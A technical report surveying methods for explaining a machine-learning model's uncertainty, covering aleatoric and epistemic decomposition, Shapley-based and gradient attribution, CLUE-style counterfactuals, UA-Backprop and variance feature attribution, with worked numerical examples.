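# Explaining why a model is uncertain with simple, general-purpose methods

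## What it means to explain a model's uncertainty

A machine-learning model takes a set of input features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. Many models also return an uncertainty estimate, a number for how unsure the model is about that prediction. Hospitals can use it to send doubtful cases to a doctor, and developers can use it to decide where to collect more data. But the number alone doesn't show why the model is unsure. Explaining uncertainty means tracing the estimate back to something in the input. One patient's prediction may be uncertain because a blood test gave an implausible value, and another's because the training data included almost nobody of that age. These cases call for different responses.

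Most methods explain a model's uncertainty with an uncertainty attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributes to the uncertainty estimate. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) formally defines an explanation method as a function that maps an input with J features to J numbers, one for the uncertainty that each feature contributes. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, describe attribution as the predominant approach. The main alternative is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input for which the model would be more certain.

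### What the estimate measures

Researchers usually divide a model's predictive uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, two patients with identical records may fare differently, and more records of the same kind will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

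The usual measure of a model's uncertainty is variance when it predicts a quantity, and the Shannon entropy of its predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, when it predicts a class. Entropy is 0 bits if the model assigns one class probability 1, and 1 bit if it splits the probability evenly between two classes. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives both measures from one rule, which defines uncertainty as the smallest loss a decision-maker can expect given the model's own probabilities. The rule gives variance for squared error and entropy for logarithmic loss.

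A single prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A classifier that outputs (0.5, 0.5) may have learned that the outcome is a coin flip, or it may have had no training data resembling the input. Practitioners therefore use an ensemble, made up of several models or several random passes through one model, and treat disagreement among its members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) describe and then criticise the standard calculation in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies of the members' individual predictions. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total gives the epistemic part, which information theorists call mutual information.

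Suppose two classifiers receive the same input, and one outputs (0.9, 0.1) while the other outputs (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each classifier alone has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, which is 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. Their average entropy is therefore 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits of the total come from disagreement between them. Now suppose both classifiers output (0.5, 0.5). The total and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. An explanation of the total alone starts from the same number in both cases, although more training data might help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second.

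Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) show in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that variance splits the same way for ensembles whose members each output a mean and a variance. The aleatoric part is the average of the variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means. If two members predict 10 and 14, with variances of 1 and 3, the aleatoric part is 2, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 6.

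The decomposition is mathematically correct, but its parts do not always measure what their names suggest. Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner that has no information about the probability of the positive class, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Nearly all of that uncertainty ought to count as epistemic, but the formula assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric part and only 0.28 to the epistemic part. A learner that has narrowed the options to "certainly positive" or "certainly negative" has a full bit of epistemic uncertainty under the formula, even though it has more information. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. The aleatoric estimate was also misleading in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, where it fell as the training set grew even though the pictures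 were no less noisy.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as random until somebody measures the coin's physical state, and then the same uncertainty becomes epistemic. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty that no number of further records with the old features would reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

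*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) goes further with a constructed example. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. The query comes from another region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. The mutual information stays at one bit however much training data is added, because none of it reveals the hidden bit, but a single label from the query's region would remove it. The example is artificial, but a hospital that trains a model on adults and applies it to children has a similar problem. A claim that more data can reduce uncertainty should therefore specify which data.

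Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how closely uncertainty estimates track the truth. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random processes, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty. Across 312 regression tasks and 17 estimation methods, the rank correlation between estimate and truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. These figures depend on how they defined the true uncertainty, and they note that the field has no universally accepted definition. They also found that many methods' aleatoric and epistemic estimates are more correlated than they should be. For one tree-based method, NGBoost-NIG, the two had a rank correlation of 1.00, so a user who asked for a separate explanation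 of each would learn almost nothing from the second.

An explanation of a model's uncertainty can fail in two ways. It can be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model computes. It can also be faithful to a poor uncertainty estimate, which no explanation method can fix.

### Attributing an output to features

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a model's output. Researchers developed it to explain predictions, but four attribution methods also recur in the work on uncertainty.

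Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, with features in the role of players. Let v(S) be the output one would expect when only the features in the set S are known, averaging over the rest. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature j. The scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. SHAP is the best-known family of algorithms for computing or approximating these scores.

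LIME makes many altered copies of the input, gets the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose weights serve as the features' scores. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes how, for tables of numbers, LIME draws the alterations from a Gaussian distribution around the input. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a neural network's output back through the layers to the input, dividing it among the units at each step while keeping the total constant.

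These procedures can explain a variance or an entropy as well as a prediction, and the ranking of features can reverse when they do. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two independent features, X and Z, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and variance Z². The best prediction is X, so an attribution of the prediction gives X all the credit. But Z alone determines the variance. At X = 0.9 and Z = 0.9, the variance is 0.81, compared with an average of 0.33. Adding Z raises the expected variance by 0.48 and adding X leaves it unchanged, whichever feature is added first. Someone who saw only the explanation of the prediction might drop Z from the model as useless.

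In real models, the inputs that drive the prediction may also drive the uncertainty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that corrects gyroscope readings and outputs both a correction and its log-variance. The same gyroscope axis ranked highest for both outputs, and the uncertainty attribution added little to the ordinary one. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) also warns that a high attribution score does not establish what caused a prediction, and the same applies to uncertainty.

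The explanations so far have been local, meaning that each concerns one case. A global explanation describes which features matter over a whole dataset. Averaging local Shapley values does not provide one, because they measure departures from the average output. In the example above, the scores of Z for the variance average to exactly zero over all cases, just like those of X. Averaging the absolute scores instead gives about 0.26 for Z and still 0 for X, which is the desired result. Other global methods do not use local scores and directly measure how uncertainty or error responds to a feature over many cases. Within the Shapley framework, *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) stresses that the choice of v determines which aspect of uncertainty the scores describe, such as the width of a prediction interval or an entropy. Two correct Shapley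 explanations of "the uncertainty" can therefore differ simply because they use different choices of v.

### Uncertainty about the explanation itself

The phrase "uncertainty in explanations" usually refers to how much an explanation would vary if it were computed again, rather than to the model's uncertainty about its prediction. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, so its scores change from run to run. Madaan and colleagues ran it 100 and then 1,000 times on one case from a diabetes dataset, with the same settings, and recorded the spread of each feature's score. They deliberately left the classifier's uncertainty out of the study. Over 100 cases from the same dataset, the correlation between a feature's score and the instability of that score was only 0.13, so features with high scores did not reliably have more stable ones. Even a very confident prediction can have an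 unstable explanation.

Retraining also changes the attribution slightly, because each training run produces a slightly different model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists how to treat this variation properly as an open problem.

The spread of explanations across an ensemble does explain the model's uncertainty when the attribution method is linear in the prediction and its scores add up to the prediction. Schiller and colleagues give these conditions for an approach they take from Bley and colleagues. If each ensemble member's prediction is explained separately with such a method, the variance of the predictions across the ensemble equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of the scores, and the variance of each feature's score can serve as that feature's uncertainty attribution. Integrated gradients and LRP meet the conditions, but LIME and versions of SHAP that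 rely on random sampling do not, because part of the spread in their scores is sampling noise unrelated to the ensemble.

### What a method may assume

Some methods for explaining uncertainty work only with a particular class of model. CLUE, a counterfactual method, needs a differentiable probabilistic model such as a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The covariance approach needs an ensemble. A team with a single ordinary classifier would have to change the model before using either method. The Python package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by inserting random layers into an existing model or duplicating it to form an ensemble. But the explanation then applies to the converted model, which may not behave exactly like the one in use.

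Some explanation methods also need access to a model's internals. Integrated gradients needs the slope of the output with respect to each input, and LRP needs the network's layers. A random forest has no useful gradients, and a model on another company's server may return only its outputs. Shapley values and LIME can work in both cases because they are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs.

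Assumptions about the kind of data are easier to overlook. Many methods measure a feature's effect by removing or altering it, so they need something to put in its place. In their tests, Schiller and colleagues draw replacement values for tables from the training data, but for images they blur the pixels. Some methods train a generative model, which produces realistic inputs, to keep every altered input plausible. This second model must then be checked too. This report is mainly about explaining uncertainty without such a model. A general-purpose method is model-agnostic, assumes no particular kind of data and needs no learned model of the data.

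Finally, a method may depend on the form of the uncertainty estimate. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* combines the errors in reconstructing each input feature into its estimate, so each feature's error serves as its attribution without extra computation. This does not work when the estimate is an entropy. The covariance approach works only when the estimate is the variance of an ensemble's predictions.

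Simplicity and model-agnosticism are separate advantages. Variance feature attribution, from Iversen and colleagues, applies an ordinary explainer to a network's variance output. It is easy to run, but a network without a variance output needs one added and then further training. The Shapley method of Watson and colleagues works with any model that has an uncertainty estimate. However, calculating it exactly for d features involves on the order of 2ᵈ sets of features, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty, so they use approximations.

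Even a general-purpose explanation method needs an uncertainty estimate to explain. Entropy can be computed directly from a single classifier's predictions, and it is often good enough. When Hofman and colleagues let models abstain on uncertain images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a single model was highly competitive with more elaborate ones. But ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images unlike anything in the training data, where epistemic uncertainty matters most. A simple explainer applied to a single model's entropy may therefore miss part of the uncertainty because the estimate itself omits it.

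Each assumption has a benefit. Gradients show the model's local behaviour directly, a generative model keeps altered inputs realistic, and an ensemble of known form allows its variance to be split exactly. The open questions are how much a general-purpose method loses by dropping these assumptions, and whether its scores still reflect what the model computes.

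## Methods that need a particular model or a learned model of the data

Some methods alter the input to see how the uncertainty estimate changes. This may produce an input that could never occur, and the model's uncertainty about it can be misleading. Several research groups therefore train a generative model to keep every change realistic. Another approach uses the internal gradients of a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble, without altering the input.

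### Why unrealistic inputs are a problem

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of disease from age, height and weight, and an explanation method scores the effect of age by replacing it with the ages of other patients. One replacement turns a 40-year-old who is 1.85 metres tall into a 4-year-old of the same height. Nothing in the training data resembles that, so the epistemic uncertainty might rise from 0.1 bits to 0.6. The method would attribute a 0.5-bit reduction in uncertainty to the patient's real age, although the rise came from an impossible combination of age and height.

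The size of the error depends on how closely the features are related. If they are independent, any mixture of observed values is plausible, so swapping them causes no error. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so changing a few of them at random usually produces something unlike a photograph.

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the effect in *Getting a CLUE* (2020) with Bayesian logistic regression and two crescent-shaped groups of points. The aleatoric part of the entropy is high where the model cannot separate the groups, while the epistemic part grows with distance from the data. But when they fitted a Bayesian neural network to similar points, the epistemic part grew along only one axis. An unrealistic input can therefore also receive an uncertainty estimate that is far too low.

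They produced such an input from an ambiguous digit in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, by changing the pixels in the direction that reduced the entropy fastest. The resulting image had low entropy but looked like noise, and some of the changed pixels are black in every real digit. A person could not learn from it what was wrong with the original digit.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question. The network does assign low entropy to the noisy image, so a developer looking for weaknesses in the network might want to see it. A doctor who asks what is unusual about a patient needs a comparison with a patient who could exist. A generative model helps answer the doctor's question, but it can hide some of the network's odd behaviour from the developer.

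### CLUE: searching for a more certain version of the input

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) is the counterfactual method that Antorán and colleagues propose. It looks for a small, realistic change that would make the model confident. To keep the change realistic, it uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model with two halves. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an input. The space of all possible lists is the latent space. For MNIST, they compress 784 pixels into 20 numbers. An explanation then takes four steps:

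1. The encoder converts the uncertain input x₀ into a starting point z in the latent space.
2. A gradient search moves z so as to lower an objective that combines the model's uncertainty with the distance from x₀. It decodes z at every step, because the model needs an ordinary input.
3. The decoder converts the final z into the counterfactual.
4. The differences between the counterfactual and x₀ serve as the explanation.

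The objective is

L(z) = H(μ(z)) + λₓ ‖μ(z) − x₀‖₁ + λ_y d_y(f(μ(z)), f(x₀))

Here μ(z) is the decoded input, f is the model's prediction and H is its uncertainty estimate, either an entropy or a standard deviation. The λₓ term adds up the absolute changes to all the features, which favours changing only a few of them. The λ_y term penalises a change in the prediction. Antorán and colleagues set λ_y to zero in their main experiments, so a counterfactual may belong to a different class from the original. Raising λ_y made such switches rarer, but the counterfactuals then usually explained less of the uncertainty.

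The value of λₓ can determine which explanation the method produces. Suppose one candidate has an entropy of 0.1 and differs from the original by 20 units in total, while another has an entropy of 0.4 and differs by 5. With λₓ = 0.01, their objectives are 0.30 and 0.45, so the method chooses the candidate with lower entropy. With λₓ = 0.03, which is close to the value for MNIST, the objectives are 0.70 and 0.55, so it chooses the candidate nearer to the original.

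No term in the objective rewards realism. That comes entirely from the decoder, because the search only considers inputs that the decoder can produce.

For an image, the explanation is a map of the changes, squared to emphasise the large ones but with their signs kept. The model would become more certain if ink were added in the positive regions and removed from the negative ones. This lets CLUE point to something missing, such as the ink that would fill the gap in an unfinished 9. For a table, Antorán and colleagues highlight every change to a categorical feature, but they highlight a change to a numerical feature only if it is at least 15 percentile points, because smaller changes might be errors in the VAE's reconstruction.

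One of their examples comes from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The model is uncertain about a woman over 45 who faces a felony charge and has one prior conviction. It would be certain if the charge were a misdemeanour and she had no prior convictions, or if she were instead a man aged 25 to 45. Both answers describe the model correctly, but they are not advice or causal claims. A single run of CLUE returns only one such answer, which can depend on where the search starts.

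CLUE did better than single gradient steps in most of Antorán and colleagues' tests with a known data-generating process, and in a user study. On real data, they judged how realistic the counterfactuals were by their distance to the nearest training example. On MNIST, CLUE reduced entropy by 0.63 and the gradient step by 0.60, but CLUE's counterfactuals were closer to training examples, with an average distance of 4.4 against 6.9. On a dataset of credit-card customers, however, the gradient step reduced entropy more (0.22 against 0.15) and its counterfactuals were closer to training examples (0.77 against 1.03), although CLUE still had the better average ratio of entropy removed to distance.

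### Several answers, or an answer without a search

*δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) addresses the problem of multiple answers by running the search from many starting points and confining it to a ball of radius δ around the original input's position in the latent space. If a step leaves the ball, the algorithm moves the point back to the surface. It keeps every result whose uncertainty falls below a threshold. For one ambiguous MNIST digit, the search found both a nearby 7 and a nearby 9 that the model classified confidently, which together explain the uncertainty better than either does alone.

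The user has to choose δ, the radius of the ball searched. In tests on the eight most uncertain MNIST digits, counterfactuals from a larger ball were more certain and covered more classes, but lay further from the original. With a small ball, the search typically found only one class. Almost all the counterfactuals lay on the ball's surface, so δ determined where the search stopped.

Many of these answers are near-duplicates. A follow-up by Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, introduces ∇-CLUE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards diversity. The reward is the determinant of a matrix of similarities, where two counterfactuals at distance d have similarity 1/(1 + d). For two counterfactuals, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94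 at a distance of 3. The reward therefore discourages duplicates strongly but grows little as already distinct answers move further apart. ∇-CLUE needed fewer counterfactuals to reach the same diversity, and average uncertainty rose only slightly.

The same paper introduces GLAM-CLUE, which removes the search for each input. The user first divides the training data into groups, such as uncertain 4s and certain 4s. The method then learns one shift θ in the latent space that turns members of the uncertain group into something like members of the certain group. It chooses θ to minimise

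λ_θ ‖θ‖₁ + average over uncertain z of [ min over certain x of ‖μ(z + θ) − x‖² ]

The expression in brackets is the squared distance from the shifted and decoded input to the nearest certain example, and the λ_θ term keeps the shift small. To explain a new uncertain 4, the method encodes it, adds θ and decodes the result. After 17.6 seconds of training, this took 0.024 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 4.68 seconds for CLUE. The counterfactuals were of comparable quality to CLUE's, and the classifier still labelled 98% of them as 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE.

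GLAM-CLUE is fast because it applies the same shift in the latent space to every uncertain 4. An unusually faint 4 and a 4 with a closed top get the same correction, so the explanation describes the group more than the individual digit. The expression above also doesn't include the model's uncertainty, which matters only when the user sorts the data into certain and uncertain groups. This makes the link between the explanation and the model looser than in CLUE. Ley and colleagues got better results by training GLAM-CLUE on counterfactuals from CLUE instead of real examples, but this requires running CLUE's slow search first.

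### Measuring the effect of each change

CLUE shows how much each pixel changed, but a large change may have had little effect on the uncertainty. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, measure that effect by combining a counterfactual with integrated gradients. For a path of images x(α) that leads from a baseline at α = 0 to the actual image at α = 1, pixel i receives the score

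∫₀¹ (∂H/∂xᵢ) (dxᵢ/dα) dα

When the output is the entropy H, the scores of all pixels sum to the entropy for the actual image minus the entropy for the baseline.

The choice of baseline affects how much of the uncertainty the scores explain. If an image has an entropy of 0.9 bits and the usual black baseline has 0.6, the scores explain only the difference of 0.3 bits. Ordinary integrated gradients also follows a straight line between the two images. Images along that line may look like nothing in the training data, and gradients there can add noise to the scores.

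Perez and colleagues use a VAE to change both the baseline and the path. For the baseline, they search the latent space for an image that resembles the original and that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. They then find the latent point that best reconstructs the original. The path runs straight between these two points in the latent space, and the decoder turns each point along it into an image. A digit therefore changes shape gradually, whereas a straight line between the images themselves would produce the two digits overlaid on each other. A short final path in pixel space corrects for any difference between the reconstruction and the original.

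Since the baseline has almost no entropy, the scores add up to roughly the original's entropy. A pixel that does not influence the classifier gets a score of zero, even if the VAE changed it a lot. A negative score means the pixel made the prediction more certain. The method can explain the entropy of an ordinary classifier, and with a Bayesian classifier it can attribute the aleatoric and epistemic parts separately.

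### UA-Backprop: passing uncertainty back through the network

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents UA-Backprop, which divides the uncertainty estimate among the classes and then passes these shares back through the network to the pixels. The method needs no generative model or search, but it does require several networks that each output class probabilities. These can be samples from a Bayesian neural network or members of an ensemble, and the experiments use ensembles of five.

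The division among classes is exact because entropy is a sum with one term for each class. Class i contributes −p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ to the total uncertainty, where p̄ᵢ is its average probability across the ensemble, and the standard calculation splits that contribution into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. For the two classifiers that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class contributes 0.50 bits, of which 0.23 are aleatoric and 0.27 are epistemic.

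The method then splits each class's share of the uncertainty among the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, because a class's probability depends on every logit. Wang and colleagues base the split on the gradients of the softmax function and rescale the fractions to sum to 1. Finally, an existing gradient method produces a map of the pixels that influence each logit. UA-Backprop rescales each map to sum to 1, multiplies it by the logit's share of the uncertainty, and adds up the results, averaging over the ensemble.

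Wang and colleagues require the final scores to be complete, meaning that they add up to the uncertainty estimate. The scores meet this requirement because the maps sum to 1, the fractions sum to 1, and the class shares sum to the estimate. They would also meet it if the maps highlighted random pixels, as long as the maps summed to 1, so completeness doesn't show that the method assigned the uncertainty to the right pixels.

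The split among the logits also depends on a setting called the temperature. For example, when a two-class network gives one class a probability of 0.9, 92% of that class's share goes to its own logit at a temperature of 0.08, which Wang and colleagues use for MNIST. At 0.55, their setting for the colour images, only 59% does. Both splits are complete, so completeness cannot determine which is right.

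They also require every score to be non-negative. They reason that input features are always imperfect, so a relevant feature must add to the uncertainty. This makes the maps easy to read, but it means no feature can be credited with making a prediction more certain. In Watson and colleagues' example, where the variance is Z², a case with Z = 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, compared with an average of 0.33. A Shapley value would show that Z lowers the variance by 0.32, but a non-negative score cannot. Similarly, a patient's clear test result may be the main reason the model is not more uncertain.

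UA-Backprop gives a separate map for each type of uncertainty. On MNIST, the maps for total uncertainty closely resembled those for aleatoric uncertainty, because the aleatoric part was usually much larger than the epistemic part.

### What these methods cost

Training the generative model can take longer than training the classifier. For photographs of faces, Perez and colleagues trained the classifier for 5 passes through the data and the generative model, a VAE, for 100. For MNIST, they trained the classifier for 10 passes and the VAE for 50. The same VAE can be reused for every later explanation, but a new kind of data requires a new one.

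CLUE and the method of Perez and colleagues also run a search for each explanation. CLUE takes up to 35 steps and recomputes the uncertainty estimate at each one. Antorán and colleagues' Bayesian network for MNIST consists of 300 stored sets of weights, so one explanation can take up to 10,500 passes through a network if each step uses them all. Wang and colleagues timed CLUE at 6.93 seconds per image on MNIST and 18.43 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.34 and 0.46 seconds for UA-Backprop. At those rates, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images processed one at a time would take CLUE 51 hours and UA-Backprop 77 minutes. CLUE can process images in batches, which reduces the difference. Its search occasionally fails to find a more certain input.

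A poor generative model is a more serious problem than a slow one, because the explanation may still look convincing. A VAE that is too small tends to smooth away whatever is unusual about an input. Suppose an image has an entropy of 1.2, its reconstruction has 0.3 and the final counterfactual has 0.1. The search accounts for only 0.2 of the total reduction of 1.1, and the VAE's reconstruction accounts for the other 0.9. Antorán and colleagues found that counterfactuals from small VAEs mostly highlighted reconstruction errors. Users of CLUE should therefore compare the entropy of the original with that of its reconstruction before they trust an explanation.

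Perez and colleagues found their method less sensitive to the VAE, but it still needs a large enough one. The method's score on one MNIST test rose from 0.47 with 4 latent dimensions to 0.74 with 32, then changed little up to 259. They limit the method to data for which a generative model can produce realistic images.

All of these methods also restrict the choice of model. CLUE's search and the path method need gradients of the uncertainty estimate, so neither is model-agnostic. CLUE works on an ordinary neural network, but it then explains only aleatoric uncertainty. UA-Backprop, as Wang and colleagues present it, applies only to classifiers.

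### The claim that ordinary tools adapt poorly

Perez and colleagues justify the added complexity of their method by claiming that plain versions of SHAP and integrated gradients "adapt poorly to target measures of uncertainty". They agree that these tools are easy to apply to an entropy, but object that the results are noisy and score badly on a test that blurs the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much the entropy falls.

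Antorán and colleagues raise two further objections to LIME and SHAP. The first is that the user must pick a class to explain, which is awkward when the model is uncertain between several. This applies when the tools explain class probabilities, as they did in the paper's comparison, but not when they explain entropy, which is a single number covering all the classes. The second objection, that the tools can only score features that are present, is stronger. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, so the explanation cannot point to missing ink.

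A simple remedy is to average the results from a black and a white baseline. This needs no generative model, and it improved integrated gradients on all three face-classification tasks in Perez and colleagues' tests. On one measure, it scored almost as high as their full method for arched eyebrows (0.42 against 0.43) but well below it for smiles (0.58 against 0.74). On simple greyscale images, a straight path from a counterfactual baseline did about as well as the path through the latent space, so the realistic baseline was enough for those images, although producing it still required a VAE.

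A generative model does not guarantee a better explanation either. CLUE scored below plain integrated gradients in Perez and colleagues' blurring test on MNIST, and Wang and colleagues found the same on three of their four datasets, with MNIST as the exception. CLUE looks for a plausible alternative input, so a test that ranks individual pixels may understate its usefulness. Still, these results do not support a general claim that uncertainty attribution needs a learned model of the data.

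The evidence against the ordinary tools also comes entirely from images. Perez and colleagues ran SHAP only on the two greyscale datasets, because it needed too much computation on larger images, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested any tables. Antorán and colleagues did use tables, but compared CLUE there with gradient steps and another counterfactual method, not with SHAP applied to the uncertainty estimate. SHAP needs much less computation on a table with ten features, and someone who knows the data can often spot an impossible combination of values without a VAE.

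## Applying ordinary attribution methods to an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate u(x) is a function of the same input features as the prediction, and it returns one number, so a tool that explains predictions can explain u(x) without modification. With SHAP, for example, the user supplies the function that computes the variance or entropy instead of the one that computes the prediction.

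Attribution methods can explain an uncertainty estimate only if the estimate varies from case to case. If a regression model attaches the same "plus or minus 10" to every prediction, there is nothing to attribute. Many ordinary models give no case-by-case estimate. The methods that take this approach therefore differ mainly in how they obtain that estimate, and most of their remaining assumptions come from that step.

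### Variance feature attribution

Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add a second output to a regression network so that it predicts a variance as well as a mean. Their method, variance feature attribution, then explains the predicted variance. The change to the network is small. If its last hidden layer has 32 units, the new output needs 32 weights and a bias.

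The training data contain outcomes but no variances, so the network has to learn the variance from the size of its own errors. It does this by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which up to constants is

L = Σᵢ [ log σ̂ᵢ² + (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² / σ̂ᵢ² ]

Here yᵢ is the outcome, μ̂ᵢ the predicted mean and σ̂ᵢ² the predicted variance. The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a variance that is too small for the error. If the error is 2, the loss is 4.00 for a variance of 1, 2.39 for a variance of 4 and 3.02 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here. Over many similar cases, the variance that minimises the loss is their average squared error.

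The average squared error can include error in the predicted mean as well as noise. If the noise has a variance of 1 but the predicted mean is off by 2, the average is 1 + 4 = 5. The network then outputs a variance of 5, and a user who reads it as aleatoric uncertainty will attribute all of it to noise in the data, although 4 of the 5 comes from the poor fit.

Training on this loss from the start makes such poor fits more likely. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace the problem to the updates for the mean, which are proportional to the error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose one case has an error of 0.1 and a predicted variance of 0.01, and another has an error of 2 and a predicted variance of 4. Dividing gives 10 and 0.5, so the case that the network already fits well counts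 20 times as much. Under squared error, the badly fitted case would count 20 times as much. As the network improves where it already fits well, its predicted variance there shrinks and the imbalance grows.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a simple sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on the squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, while one trained with the Gaussian loss still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million. In a second dataset, on predicting object motion, the network gave high variances to the cases it had fitted poorly, and these were the most important ones to model correctly. An attribution method could faithfully identify the features that mark such cases, and the user would still wrongly conclude that the cases are noisy.

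Iversen and colleagues therefore train first on the squared error alone and switch to the Gaussian loss once the mean fits reasonably well. The first stage can be an existing trained network, which avoids retraining a large model. Seitzer and colleagues instead multiply each case's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power β, and treat this factor as a constant when computing the updates. At β = 0 this is the ordinary Gaussian loss, and at β = 1 the updates to the mean are the same as under squared error. At β = 0.5, which generally worked best in their experiments, the two cases above have equal influence.

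Once the network has a variance output, Iversen and colleagues apply SHAP, integrated gradients or LRP to it. Only the SHAP version is model-agnostic, but none of the three needs an ensemble or a generative model. In Iversen and colleagues' benchmark, the method usually did better than CLUE.

The method assumes that the user can modify and fine-tune the network and that the outcome has roughly Gaussian noise. A Gaussian distribution is convenient because the network can output its mean and variance separately. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so explaining the variance would only repeat the explanation of the prediction. The variance output covers only aleatoric uncertainty. The loss does not train the network to raise the variance for inputs unlike the training data, so a network trained on adults may predict a small variance for a child.

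### A worked example

Suppose a network has learned that an outcome has mean 5x₁ and variance x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. For the input (2, 3), the mean is 10 and the variance is 9. Over all inputs, the mean averages 0 and the variance averages 1.

The Shapley calculation for the variance starts with neither feature known, when the expected variance is 1. Learning x₁ = 2 leaves it at 1, and learning x₂ = 3 raises it to 9. The order doesn't matter here, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 8. For the mean, the same procedure gives 10 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so neither feature has a nonzero score in both explanations.

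The scores for the variance are in squared units, which are hard to interpret if the outcome is in minutes or dollars. A user can explain the standard deviation instead. It is 3 for this input and 0.80 on average, so x₂ scores 2.20.

With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 9 instead of 8, because the variance at the baseline is 0 and not the average of 1. The difference matters more for the input (2, 0.5), whose variance of 0.25 is below average. The Shapley value of x₂ is then −0.75, which correctly shows that x₂ makes this prediction more certain than most. Integrated gradients gives +0.25, because no input can have a lower variance than the baseline. Moving the baseline to (0, 1), where the variance is average, gives −0.75 here and 8 for the first input, matching the Shapley values.

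A baseline that suits a prediction may not suit its uncertainty. Featurespace, the company where Perez and colleagues developed their method, explains why a blank image is a poor baseline for entropy. The model probably scores all classes about equally on a blank image, which makes the image a suitable baseline for a class score but also means that its entropy is high.

### Sharing out information and entropy

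Watson and colleagues compare several quantities that Shapley values for uncertainty could divide among the features, and the results can differ even in sign. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a model gives one patient a 50% probability of having it. The entropy is 0.47 bits for the overall distribution of outcomes, p, and 1 bit for the patient's distribution, pₓ. Suppose also that the model's predictions have an average entropy of 0.30 bits.

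| Quantity divided among the features | Formula | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the features carry about the outcome | Σ pₓ log₂(pₓ / p) | 0.74 bits |
| Reduction in entropy from knowing the features | H(p) − H(pₓ) | −0.53 bits |
| Entropy compared with the average prediction | H(pₓ) − average H(pₓ) | 0.70 bits |

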